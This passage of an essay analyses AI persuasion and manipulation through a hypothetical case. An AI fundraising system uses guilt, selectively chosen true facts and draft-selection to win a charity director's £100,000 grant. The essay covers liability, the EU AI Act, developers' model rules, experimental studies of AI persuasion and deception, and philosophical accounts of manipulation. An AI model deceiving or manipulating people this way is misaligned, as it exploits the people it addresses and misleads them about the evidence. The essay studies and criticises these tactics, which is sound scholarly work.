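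**The deployer.** The company behind the reading programme set the target, ran the test and received the money. If the director's approval was invalid, the company owes the charity £100,000 even if it was not at fault. It should also hand back control of the grants and show the director how it selected the message. If the company was reckless or negligent, the charity may have a claim for further losses. The company is like an employer who pays a salesman on commission and never asks how he sells. Employers often have to answer for frauds that their salesmen commit at work, including those they knew nothing about.

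**The developer.** The firm that trained the underlying model has probably never dealt with the charity and does not have its money, so it makes little sense to ask the firm for a refund. The director could more reasonably expect it to take care by testing whether the model tends to manipulate people, reducing that tendency and warning deployers about what remains. Her claim is stronger if the model learned to use guilt during its training than if the deployer's test brought this out later. Even then, she would share the claim with everyone the model might influence, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties had no dealings with each other.

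### The European ban and the developers' rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers both developers and deployers. It bans them from selling or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- It does so "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
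- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

The ban combines several accounts of manipulation. Subliminal techniques bypass reason in the strict sense, and deceptive techniques are a form of trickery. Impairing someone's ability to decide resembles Jason Hanna's version of bypass, in which manipulation makes deliberation worse. Open Pressure probably falls outside the ban, because the director who gives in to the daily calls is fully informed.

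The words "or the effect" remove the need to prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour, so the ban could apply to the approval test. But the word "purposefully" seems to require intention, and nobody purposefully chose guilt as a tactic. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to. This broader reading is more sensible, because a company could otherwise avoid the ban by letting software find the tactics.

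The harm condition distinguishes the ban from a right against manipulation. Conditioning that led to no large request could still infringe Douglas's right against mental interference, but significant harm would be hard to show. The ban also differs in its remedy. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Article 5 does not itself entitle the charity to a refund.

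Developers also write rules for the models themselves. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models not to exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass people's rational agency, which is a bypass account of manipulation. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's norms for emotion and attention. Anthropic also tells Claude to treat influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This resembles the Kantian test of possible consent, since the target has no chance to refuse a method that must stay secret. A separate rule against creating false impressions through selective framing would forbid Selected Truths.

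The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a different emphasis. It tells models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, and lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. The concern about whose ends the conversation serves is Kantian, and the examples are mostly forms of trickery. But in the charity case the agenda belongs to the deployer, so this rule does not clearly apply. Other parts of the document partly fill this gap, including a default rule against misleading users and a commitment not to allow OpenAI's models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

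Neither company's rules give the director a legal claim. They also govern how a model behaves, while the problem in the approval test comes from how the deployer chooses among the model's messages. Suppose a model breaks the rule against manipulation in one draft out of 500. If it writes 5,000 drafts, about ten will be manipulative. If those ten get the most approvals, the testing software will pick one of them, and every director will receive a manipulative message from a model that almost never writes one. The deployer can prevent this only by checking the winning message before sending it. A list of forbidden words would not be enough because, as Klenk points out, a sentence like "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

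## What honest persuasion is, and how well AI systems do it

A deployer who checks an AI system's messages before sending them needs a standard to check them against. Honesty is an obvious one, but it comes in at least three grades, each more demanding than the last:

1. *True statements.* Everything the message says is true.
2. *A true picture.* The overall impression is true as well. A careful listener who relies on the message ends up believing roughly what she would believe if she had all the relevant evidence that the speaker has.
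3. *Open selection.* The speaker also tells the listener what he wants from her and how he chose what to say.

False Figures does not meet the first grade. Selected Truths meets the first but not the second. Tested Arguments meets the second, but meets the third only if the director knows about the thousands of drafts.

The second grade allows a speaker to take sides. A fundraiser may argue for her programme as hard as she likes if she includes the facts that would change a listener's view of it. But even if the programme is the charity's best option, a message that makes the director certain of this gives a false picture when the evidence leaves real doubt.

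Honesty also differs from rational persuasion. Open Pressure could meet all three grades, but the daily calls give the director no reason to think the programme works.

### How true facts can mislead

The gap between the first two grades, which also arises in the law of half-truths, can be very large. Suppose a listener has no idea whether a claim is true, so she puts the odds at 1 to 1, or 50%. Twenty independent facts bear on the claim, of which ten each double the odds and ten each halve them. If she heard all twenty, she would end up back at 50%.

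Now a speaker tells her five of the favourable facts and stops. If she treats them as a fair sample of the evidence, she doubles the odds five times and reaches 32 to 1, or about 97%. She is then almost sure of something the full evidence leaves open, even though every statement was true and her arithmetic was correct.

A listener who knows how the speaker chose his facts should move far less. Suppose she knows that there were twenty, and that he would report five favourable ones if he could find them. All she learns is that at least five of the twenty were favourable. That was almost certain to happen if the claim is true, but there was also about an 85% chance of it if the claim is false. She should therefore move only from 50% to about 54%. (This assumes that each fact had a two-in-three chance of favouring a true claim and a one-in-three chance of favouring a false one, which is why a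 favourable fact doubles the odds.)

The number of facts he had to choose from matters too. If there had been only ten, the same five should take her to about 81%. So the speaker's admission that he picked his best facts helps her only a little if she cannot tell how many he had. A human fundraiser may know a handful of schools, whereas an AI system with records from hundreds could nearly always find five good results.

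### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of AI and human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and published their plans in advance. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The researchers measured each effect against a control group who chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

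The human experts, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, had a good deal of help. They chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
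|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' small improvement after coaching could be due to chance. Without limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

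Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI down also lowered its ratings, most for the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned, and less for how well it seemed to understand them.

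The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The limits changed the length and speed of the AI's replies as well as the number of claims, so their effect can't be attributed to any one of these. Coaching also raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies they still made fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them.

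The fourth experiment is closer to the charity case because people gave away money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person than the control group, and the AI raised about 21 pence more, over three times the canvassers' increase. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

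A £1 bonus is much smaller than a £100,000 grant, and the participants were giving away their own money rather than an organisation's. But other experiments also show that AI can change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of 19.7 percentage points on signing real petitions. In that research, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act, so the number of claims may explain changes in opinion better than changes in behaviour.

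### Does more persuasive mean less accurate?

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes AI persuasive. The researchers tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. They then used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and found that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

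Most changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. But the same instruction cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower.

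One of the methods they tested resembles Tested Arguments. At each turn the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, a second model predicted which would change the person's mind most, and the system sent that one. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models became only about 0.6 points more persuasive, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. Adapting messages to the individual increased persuasiveness by about 0.4 points on average. A system that compared thousands of drafts might gain more, but these results suggest that choosing replies for their predicted effect makes a modest difference in a single conversation.

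The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models that made more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. If this is right, a persuader could meet the first grade of honesty without becoming much less persuasive, at least on political questions where each side has many true points to make.

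Listeners are unlikely to enforce even the first grade. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on audiences.

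### Persuading people of falsehoods with truths

The experiments on political persuasion checked claims one at a time, so they are evidence about the first grade only. The second grade is hard to test on a question like tax policy, because people disagree about the true picture, but it is easier to test on conspiracy theories.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI system argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. When GPT-4o argued for a theory without being told to be accurate, belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. When the AI argued against a theory, belief fell by 11 points, and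 the instruction made no reliable difference.

The first grade protected people a good deal, but only partly by making false theories harder to defend. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI had to defend a theory truthfully, it did not really try, and it often ended up arguing against the theory while setting out the facts. When it did try, it had about 64% of its usual effect.

Belief rose by about 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of the restricted AI's conversations, which suggests that its false claims, about 6% of the total, were not the only cause. Costello and colleagues call this kind of persuasion *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion it supports, a distinction close to that between the first two grades.

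Ordinary training may make paltering worse. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people can rate an answer highly without noticing what it leaves out. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) looked at how often people made poor decisions after dealing with an AI assistant in a marketplace. It found that paltering did nearly twice as much harm after such training as before, and more harm than making unverified claims.

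The charity case would make a good test of the second grade. Researchers could send different messages to different directors, then ask each director how many months of reading age the average pupil gained (the right answer is 2.4). A message that won many approvals while keeping the directors' estimates near 2.4 would show that persuasion can give a true picture and still be effective. None of the experiments on political persuasion did anything like this.

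### Measuring manipulation

Researchers have to define manipulation before they can count manipulative messages, and their definitions borrow from the philosophical accounts. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report notes that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. Tested Arguments could count as both, because the arguments are honest but the director may not know how the system chose them.

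In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) define rationally persuasive AI as AI that provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative AI exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine the person's decision-making. This definition of manipulation combines the bypass and trickery accounts. Selected Truths again seems to fit both categories, since the facts about the three schools are relevant but the message as a whole misrepresents the programme. El-Sayed and colleagues say that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice.

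Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on that work in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. They separate the harm in the process, which they think manipulation always causes, from any harm in the outcome. A person who resists a guilt trip suffers only the first kind.

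Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Each person had one of three experiences:

- Gemini 3 Pro argued for one option with instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Gemini 3 Pro had the same covert goal but no instruction to use those tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
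- The person read cards that favoured one option, with no AI involved.

The researchers then measured whether people had changed their minds and whether they would act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

In the policy conversations, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. But the more manipulative version was usually no better at changing what people believed or did. On public policy, for example, the two versions were about equally effective, and both were generally more effective than the cards. The instructions did help in a few comparisons, such as getting people to switch from one supplement to the other.

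Appeals to guilt were associated with less success. That may be because a model turns to guilt when someone is already resisting, so the finding does not show that guilt trips backfire. It is still some evidence against the assumption that the system in Guilt would have found the most effective approach.

These results do not show that honest persuasion works about as well as manipulation, because Akbulut and colleagues did not test honest persuasion in a demanding sense. Even the version without manipulative instructions argued for one side and hid its goal, so it fell short of the third grade and may have fallen short of the second. The eight tactics also do not include leaving out relevant facts, so a reply like the one in Selected Truths could count as free of manipulation, and the 8.8% figure may be too low on a trickery account.

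### Does it help to tell people?

For the Kantian test of possible consent, it matters whether an influence still works once people know about it, and a few experiments have begun to test this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a notice that people were talking to an AI with a fuller one that also said the AI was trying to persuade them and explained how such systems influence people. The additional information reduced persuasion by 6.8 points. People did not leave the conversation early, so the most likely explanation is that they read the arguments more critically.

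In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". With an ordinary search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22% of people chose one. With an AI assistant instructed to promote those books, 61% did. When people saw a warning at the start and a clear label on each sponsored book, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the assistant was instead told to hide what it was doing, fewer people chose a sponsored book (41%), but very few of them could identify which books it had promoted.

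Afterwards, Salvi and colleagues told everyone which books were sponsored and offered them a second chance to swap their book for a dollar. In each group that faced active persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Most people who had chosen to keep their book still kept it. This is weak evidence that they would have agreed to the persuasion beforehand, because people often stand by their choices and only a dollar was at stake.

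In both experiments, people were told the persuader's aim in advance, but not how it had chosen each message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which looks at AI systems that adapt to people's physical reactions, similarly notes that people may learn that a system uses a tactic without learning when or how it shaped a given reply. None of these experiments fully tested the third grade. To do that, researchers would have to tell people something like "this is the version, out of 5,000, that we predicted would work best on you." If the message then persuaded people just as well, its effect would not depend on hiding the selection.

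### How long the effects last

Most of the change in people's opinions fades. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their 2026 experiments that September. Among those who answered again about policy, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This was still slightly larger than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

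These figures come from people who mostly had one conversation on each topic. The charity's system can talk to the director every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make an effect last or grow. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns recorded over several sessions, should help researchers find out.

Fading effects also matter less when the goal is to get money than when it is to change opinions. The director does not get the £100,000 back when her enthusiasm wears off, so a message only has to persuade her for an afternoon. The system could more easily lose control of future grants, because she may have second thoughts and take that control back unless the system persuades her again first.

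## How each account judges honest persuasion optimized for effect

In Tested Arguments, the system gives the director the full results and good reasons for agreeing, and it discloses its goal. It also writes thousands of drafts and sends the one most likely to persuade her. If anything is wrong, it is this way of choosing the message. This is optimized persuasion, in which a speaker chooses the content, order or timing of a message for its measured or predicted effect on the listener.

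Optimizing a message is not suspicious in itself. A fundraiser who tries three opening lines on a colleague and keeps the best one has optimized her appeal, and no donor would complain. An objection to Tested Arguments therefore has to identify a feature that ordinary rehearsal lacks.

### Accurate messages that distort attention

The director knows how many schools improved and what the average gain was, so on a trickery account there seems to be no mistake and therefore no manipulation. Claudia Mills would probably agree, even though her remark about reasons as levers fits the system well. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", but the system's reasons are good.

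But a person can have accurate figures and still focus on the wrong things, which Noggle counts as a kind of mistake. Suppose the winning draft spends four paragraphs on a girl who learned to read and one clear sentence on the seven schools where nothing changed. The director could state the average correctly but still think mostly about the girl when deciding.

Selecting for effect makes this kind of distortion likely. Suppose drafts differ in how clearly they present the real reasons and in how far they pull attention towards the favourable facts. If the two vary independently along a bell curve and contribute equally to persuasiveness, the most persuasive of 5,000 drafts will typically be high on both, and will distort attention more than about 99.5% of the drafts. Even if differences in distortion affect persuasiveness only a third as much as differences in clarity, the most persuasive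 draft will typically be more distorting than about 88% of them.

The message in Tested Arguments leaves the director with a true picture, so this does not show that the case is wrong. But it does mean that a real system would seldom send such a message unless someone had made sure of it.

Emphasis can be honest, since every speaker has to put something first. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who is arguing with Bob about abortion. She keeps quiet about some facts of fetal development because she thinks he would wrongly count them against her pro-choice position. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and argues that it wrongs Bob, even though Anna believes her conclusion and gives him sound arguments for it. He doesn't object to speakers who put their strongest evidence first or run out of time for the rest, but he does object to hiding a fact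 in the fine print so that the listener will miss it. On this view, the story about the girl is acceptable if the sentence about the seven schools is where the director will notice it.

### Strong reasons and many reasons

The case is easiest to judge under a strict reading of a bypass account. On that reading, the message isn't manipulative, because the director reads it, thinks about it and decides without her reasoning being bypassed.

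*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* defines manipulation as hidden influence, which makes the verdict less clear. The director can see the arguments, but she cannot see the other drafts and could not easily find out about them. The verdict then depends on whether the system discloses that it selected the message from those drafts. Taken literally, though, the definition would also make the fundraiser manipulative if she never mentions her rehearsal. Alan Strudler, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, suggests a narrower condition. He says it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain." The fundraiser's opening line would work just as well if the donor knew about the rehearsal. Nobody has yet tested whether the same is true of a message chosen from thousands.

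Douglas's right against mental interference covers processes that are insensitive to the relevant reasons. Whether it applies here depends on whether the director's confidence follows the strength of the system's reasons or only their number. A message that lists twelve reasons should move her more than one that lists two if the twelve are separate findings, but not if they are the same two findings reworded. The company could test this by sending some directors a list of twelve weak reasons. If those directors approved just as often, the length of the list would be what persuaded them. The finding that AI systems persuade people better when they make more claims does not settle this, because more claims can also be more evidence.

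Even if the length of the list partly influenced the director, Douglas's right may not cover this case, because it protects people only against significant changes. One decision about one grant is a smaller change than the habit the director acquires in Conditioning of approving everything. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* defends a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which protects people against nonrational interventions in general. Under that right, a director who gave in to sheer repetition would also have a complaint, but one who responded to the findings would not.

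Good reasons can also crowd out someone's own thinking. *Paternalistic Persuasion* reports the philosopher George Tsai's view that rational persuasion can be paternalistic when the persuader acts out of concern and distrust, conveys that the listener is not capable enough of reasoning, and gets in the way of her reasoning for herself. A system that answered each of the director's doubts before she had finished typing it might get in the way of her reasoning. But the company wants a grant and is not trying to protect her from herself, so "paternalism" seems the wrong word. And in Tested Arguments she gets one message, which she can put away until the next morning, so she has time to reason for herself.

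### Consent to the method

A practice fails Breakey's "sunlight test" if it can be effective only without the other person's understanding and consent. Tested Arguments probably passes, because the director could consent to everything that happens in it. She could tell the system to write any number of drafts and send her the best one, and the method could still work. Renzo's account also seems to permit it, since the message helps her respond to the reasons she has.

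A Kantian may still object that the system uses reasons only because of their effect on the person it is persuading. Critics make a similar complaint about political microtargeting, in which a campaign uses data about individual voters to decide which messages each one sees. Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland discuss this complaint in *Microtargeting People as a Mere Means*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection.

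In Kantian terms, the campaign needs the voter's decision, just as Kant's borrower needs the lender's. It treats her beliefs and worries as evidence of which message will work, without asking whether she minds. If the message works only because she does not know this, she has had no chance to accept or refuse what the campaign is really doing, which is a good reason to say that it has used her merely as a means.

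The charge is much weaker if the message would have worked anyway. The director knows what the system wants and can turn it down, as a taxi driver can with a passenger. She had no chance to refuse the drafting, but it does nothing to her. Only the message reaches her, and people don't need permission to send an honest message with relevant reasons. The system may have a poor attitude without wronging the person it persuades, like the surgeon who gives a true warning to fill her operating list.

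### The same message from two systems

Two systems could send the director identical messages. The first would have sent anything that got her approval, and the draft that worked best happened to be honest. The second considered only drafts that would show her the real reasons for and against agreeing, then chose the most persuasive.

On Klenk's account, only the first system is manipulative, because it disregards whether its method reveals reasons. Gorin would probably draw the same distinction, since his candidate Green is manipulative because Green would argue just as readily for whatever the polls favour. Tested Arguments, as described, could involve either system.

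The director reads the same words and learns the same things in both cases, so it is harder to say what complaint she has against only the first system. The most likely answer is that the first system exposed her to a risk, and Graff thinks exposing someone to a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows. The company therefore has a reason to change the first system, but the director has no reason to ask for the money back.

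Gibert's Reductive View requires the violation of some other right, which is hard to find here. The system has not lied to the director, threatened her or harassed her. Donors do not seem to have a right to know how a speaker chose his words, since nobody thinks a charity owes them a list of the drafts its marketing team rejected. A better candidate is the right not to be misled, if the system's silence about its drafts gives the director a false impression of what she is reading.

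### What would the company say if it were honest?

According to the political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea, someone who offers reasons avoids manipulation by meeting two conditions. She must consider the reasons suitable herself, and she must intend to give relevant, truthful information without hiding what bears on her intentions.

Many nudges offer no reasons at all, so Dowding and Oprea ask what the person responsible would say if she truthfully explained why she arranged things as she did. A cafeteria manager might say that she put the healthy food at eye level because people tend to choose what they see there, and she would like them to eat well. A supermarket manager might have to say that the eye-level shelves went to the highest bidder. They then ask how embarrassed the speaker would be and whether the listener would feel manipulated. Unless the explanation is actually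 given, they think some manipulation remains, but it may be very mild.

Tested Arguments is partly an argument and partly a nudge, because the director can see the letter's reasons but not how the letter was selected. An honest disclosure might read: "We wrote 5,000 versions of this letter, all with the same results in them, and sent the one we thought most likely to get you to agree." The company's staff might find that slightly awkward to send. In Guilt, the disclosure would have to say something like: "We keep mentioning the library because people approve more when they feel guilty, and our files show that it wasn't your fault." Few people would put that in a letter. By this test, Tested Arguments is only mildly manipulative.

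The company could fail the condition about suitable reasons without lying. Suppose its staff privately think that £100,000 is far too much to pay for a gain of 2.4 months. Every reason in the message may be true, but the staff would not accept those reasons for spending their own money.

Embarrassment is not a very reliable guide, because some people are hard to embarrass. T. M. Wilkinson raises a similar problem for the principle that governments should use only policies they could defend in public, since some governments are comfortable defending very manipulative ones. The director's reaction seems a better guide than the company's. Dowding and Oprea suspect that people do not feel manipulated if they agree with the reasons behind an influence, but someone can share a goal and still resent the method. For example, the director may love the idea of children reading and still be furious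 about the guilt trip.

### Four changes to the case

**No disclosure.** The company could hide its aim or its selection of the message from the director. Hiding the selection matters less if the aim is obvious. Breakey thinks rational manipulation occurs only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect it, and most people expect salespeople to argue for what they are selling. A director who gets a letter from a fundraiser should assume someone chose the words with care.

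Hiding the aim is more serious. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* distinguishes persuading from informing by whether the communicator intends to move people in a particular direction. If the system presents itself as a neutral adviser on literacy grants, the director will think it is informing her and give its choice of facts more weight than she would give a fundraiser's. Its silence then misleads her about the evidence, which is wrong on both the trickery and Kantian accounts, and Gibert can appeal to the right not to be misled. If she would have refused had she known, the case may even resemble fraud. The law of undue influence might also help her, because she trusted the system to advise her.

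**A private psychological profile.** Suppose the system has read the director's private messages and learned that her late brother never learned to read. It opens its letter with a true and relevant paragraph about adults who cannot read. Most people would find this disturbing. Gibert can explain why without appealing to a right against manipulation, because reading the messages violated the director's privacy. If the system had learned about her brother from an interview she gave to a newspaper, the letter would seem tactless at worst. Jongepier and Klenk list personalisation and opacity among the factors that can make online manipulation worse, and the letter based on her private messages has both.

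The privacy violation gives her a complaint of her own, but it probably does not invalidate the grant. She was right about what the charity was paying for, and the paragraph was relevant to the decision.

Tailoring messages to people can also mislead them without invading anyone's privacy. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, describes Peter, an honest politician who uses only well-reasoned, evidence-based arguments. He collects data about voters and shows each one only the arguments most likely to convince them. Mitchell thinks Peter breaks the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. Someone who gives a driver directions to the station but omits that the road is one-way breaks the same rule. Voters assume Peter has told them what he mainly stands for, but each has seen a different part of it. Brevity does not excuse Peter,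 because his campaign repeats the same few arguments to each voter and could have used that time for the others.

A company could do the same to directors, telling a thrifty one that the programme is cheap and another that teachers like it. In the original case the harm is limited, because the director gets the full results whatever else the letter contains. Tailoring can also help the listener. For example, a financial adviser who knows that a client worries about the environment should not waste time recommending oil companies. Mitchell's argument is most convincing for elections, where voters must judge the same candidate together and have more need to know what he tells the others.

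**Selection for truth as well as effect.** The company could show its drafts to test readers and reject any that left them with a wrong idea of the average gain or far too sure that the programme was the best use of the money. It would then choose the most persuasive of the remaining drafts.

On Klenk's account this changes the verdict, since the company no longer disregards whether its message reveals reasons. On a trickery account the verdict stays the same, but the company has much better reason to believe that the message causes no mistake. The company should not let the system that writes the drafts also predict what readers will believe, because selection would then favour drafts that fool the predictor, and those might also fool the director.

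**An equally able adviser.** Tested Arguments is worrying partly because it seems unfair to set thousands of drafts against a busy director. Suppose she has an AI adviser as capable as the company's system. It can point out that four paragraphs concern one pupil, and look for cheaper programmes and for anything the company has left out. The selection is then no longer hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, because she can easily learn of it. The terms of exchange are also much fairer, which matters if Greenspan is right that manipulation sets up unfair ones.

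Having an adviser does not make every method acceptable. A lie told to someone with a good lawyer is still a lie, and Dowding and Oprea say that an influence can still be manipulative after its targets have become better at resisting it. The adviser mainly helps by making mistakes less likely and refusal easier. It also creates a new dependence, because if the director does whatever her adviser recommends, the company's system only has to persuade the adviser.

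### A million permissible conversations

Suppose one system has honest conversations with a million people who control grants, and one in fifty lets it decide where their grants go. If each of those 20,000 people gives away £100,000 a year, the system decides where £2 billion a year goes, and none of the million has a complaint about how it talked to them.

One could defend this result with Nozick's argument about Wilt Chamberlain. He imagined a million basketball fans who each gladly pay 25 cents extra to watch Chamberlain play, which makes him rich. Nozick thought that if the fans were entitled to their money and chose to give it to Chamberlain, nobody can object to his having it. By similar reasoning, the 20,000 people were entitled to delegate their decisions, so the system is entitled to make them.

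Philosophers in the republican tradition of thought about freedom (unrelated to the American party) would object. They hold that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, calls this condition domination. Marianna Capasso takes a neo-republican approach to manipulation in her chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, but people can dominate others without manipulating anyone.

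In the example, the applicants are the people most exposed to domination. A school that needs money for books may find that most of the likely funders now follow the same system. The school cannot vote the system out or appeal to anyone else, and it never had a conversation in which it could have said no. Nozick's argument covers only the people who agreed. Relying on one system is also dangerous in practice, because a single flaw affects every applicant at once, whereas some mistakes cancel out when 20,000 directors judge separately.

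The natural reply is that this is a different wrong, because it concerns the power the system ends up with, not the way it persuaded any particular director. The school would have the same complaint if the directors had chosen the system by drawing lots. The remedies also differ. Returning one charity's £100,000 would do almost nothing for the school, which needs a right of appeal, a limit on how many funders one system may control, or directors who can easily take their authority back. Similarly, under competition law, regulators may restrict what a firm does with its market position even if it won that position by selling better products and cheated no customers.

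This reply seems right, but scale still affects what an honest message has to include. A director considering delegating would want to know that 19,999 others already have, because her charity might be one of the last places a rejected school could turn to. If the system leaves that out, it doesn't give her a true picture of what she is agreeing to.

### The six cases compared

The table applies four accounts to the original cases and splits Guilt by whether the director has seen the files. "Bypass" means Douglas's right against mental interference, and "Reductive" means Gibert's view plus whatever other rights seem plausible. "Maybe" means the answer depends on details the case leaves open. Klenk's account is not in the table because it covers only what counts as manipulation, not whether manipulation is wrong.

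| Case | Trickery: wrong | Trickery: fraud-like | Bypass: wrong | Bypass: fraud-like | Kantian: wrong | Kantian: fraud-like | Reductive: wrong | Reductive: fraud-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Figures | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selected Truths | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Guilt, files hidden | Yes | Probably | No | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
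| Guilt, files seen | Yes | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | No |
| Conditioning | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Probably | Probably | Maybe | Yes | Probably |
| Open Pressure | Maybe | No | No | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | No |
| Tested Arguments | No | No | Maybe | No | Maybe | No | No | No |

An act with a "no" in the bypass columns may still be wrong. Douglas, for example, can condemn False Figures as a lie without calling it mental interference. The accounts disagree more about which cases are wrong than about which resemble fraud. Conditioning is the main exception, because it involves no false belief about the grant but may be the most serious interference with the director's judgment.

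### Acting without knowing which account is true

A company that wants to avoid wronging anyone may not know which account is correct. Suppose it gives trickery accounts a 40% chance of being right, Kantian accounts 30%, bypass accounts 20% and the Reductive View 10%. These numbers are illustrative, and treating the accounts as rivals is a simplification, since each could be right about some cases.

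The company is choosing between two policies. Under the quiet policy, it selects drafts only for the approvals they win and tells directors nothing about the selection. Under the careful policy, it first rejects drafts that give test readers a false impression, and it tells directors how it chose the message. For each account, the company then estimates how likely each policy is to wrong a director if that account is correct.

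| Account | Chance that it is correct | Chance of a wrong, quiet policy | Chance of a wrong, careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Kantian | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Bypass | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Reductive | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Weighted total | | 28% | 7.5% |

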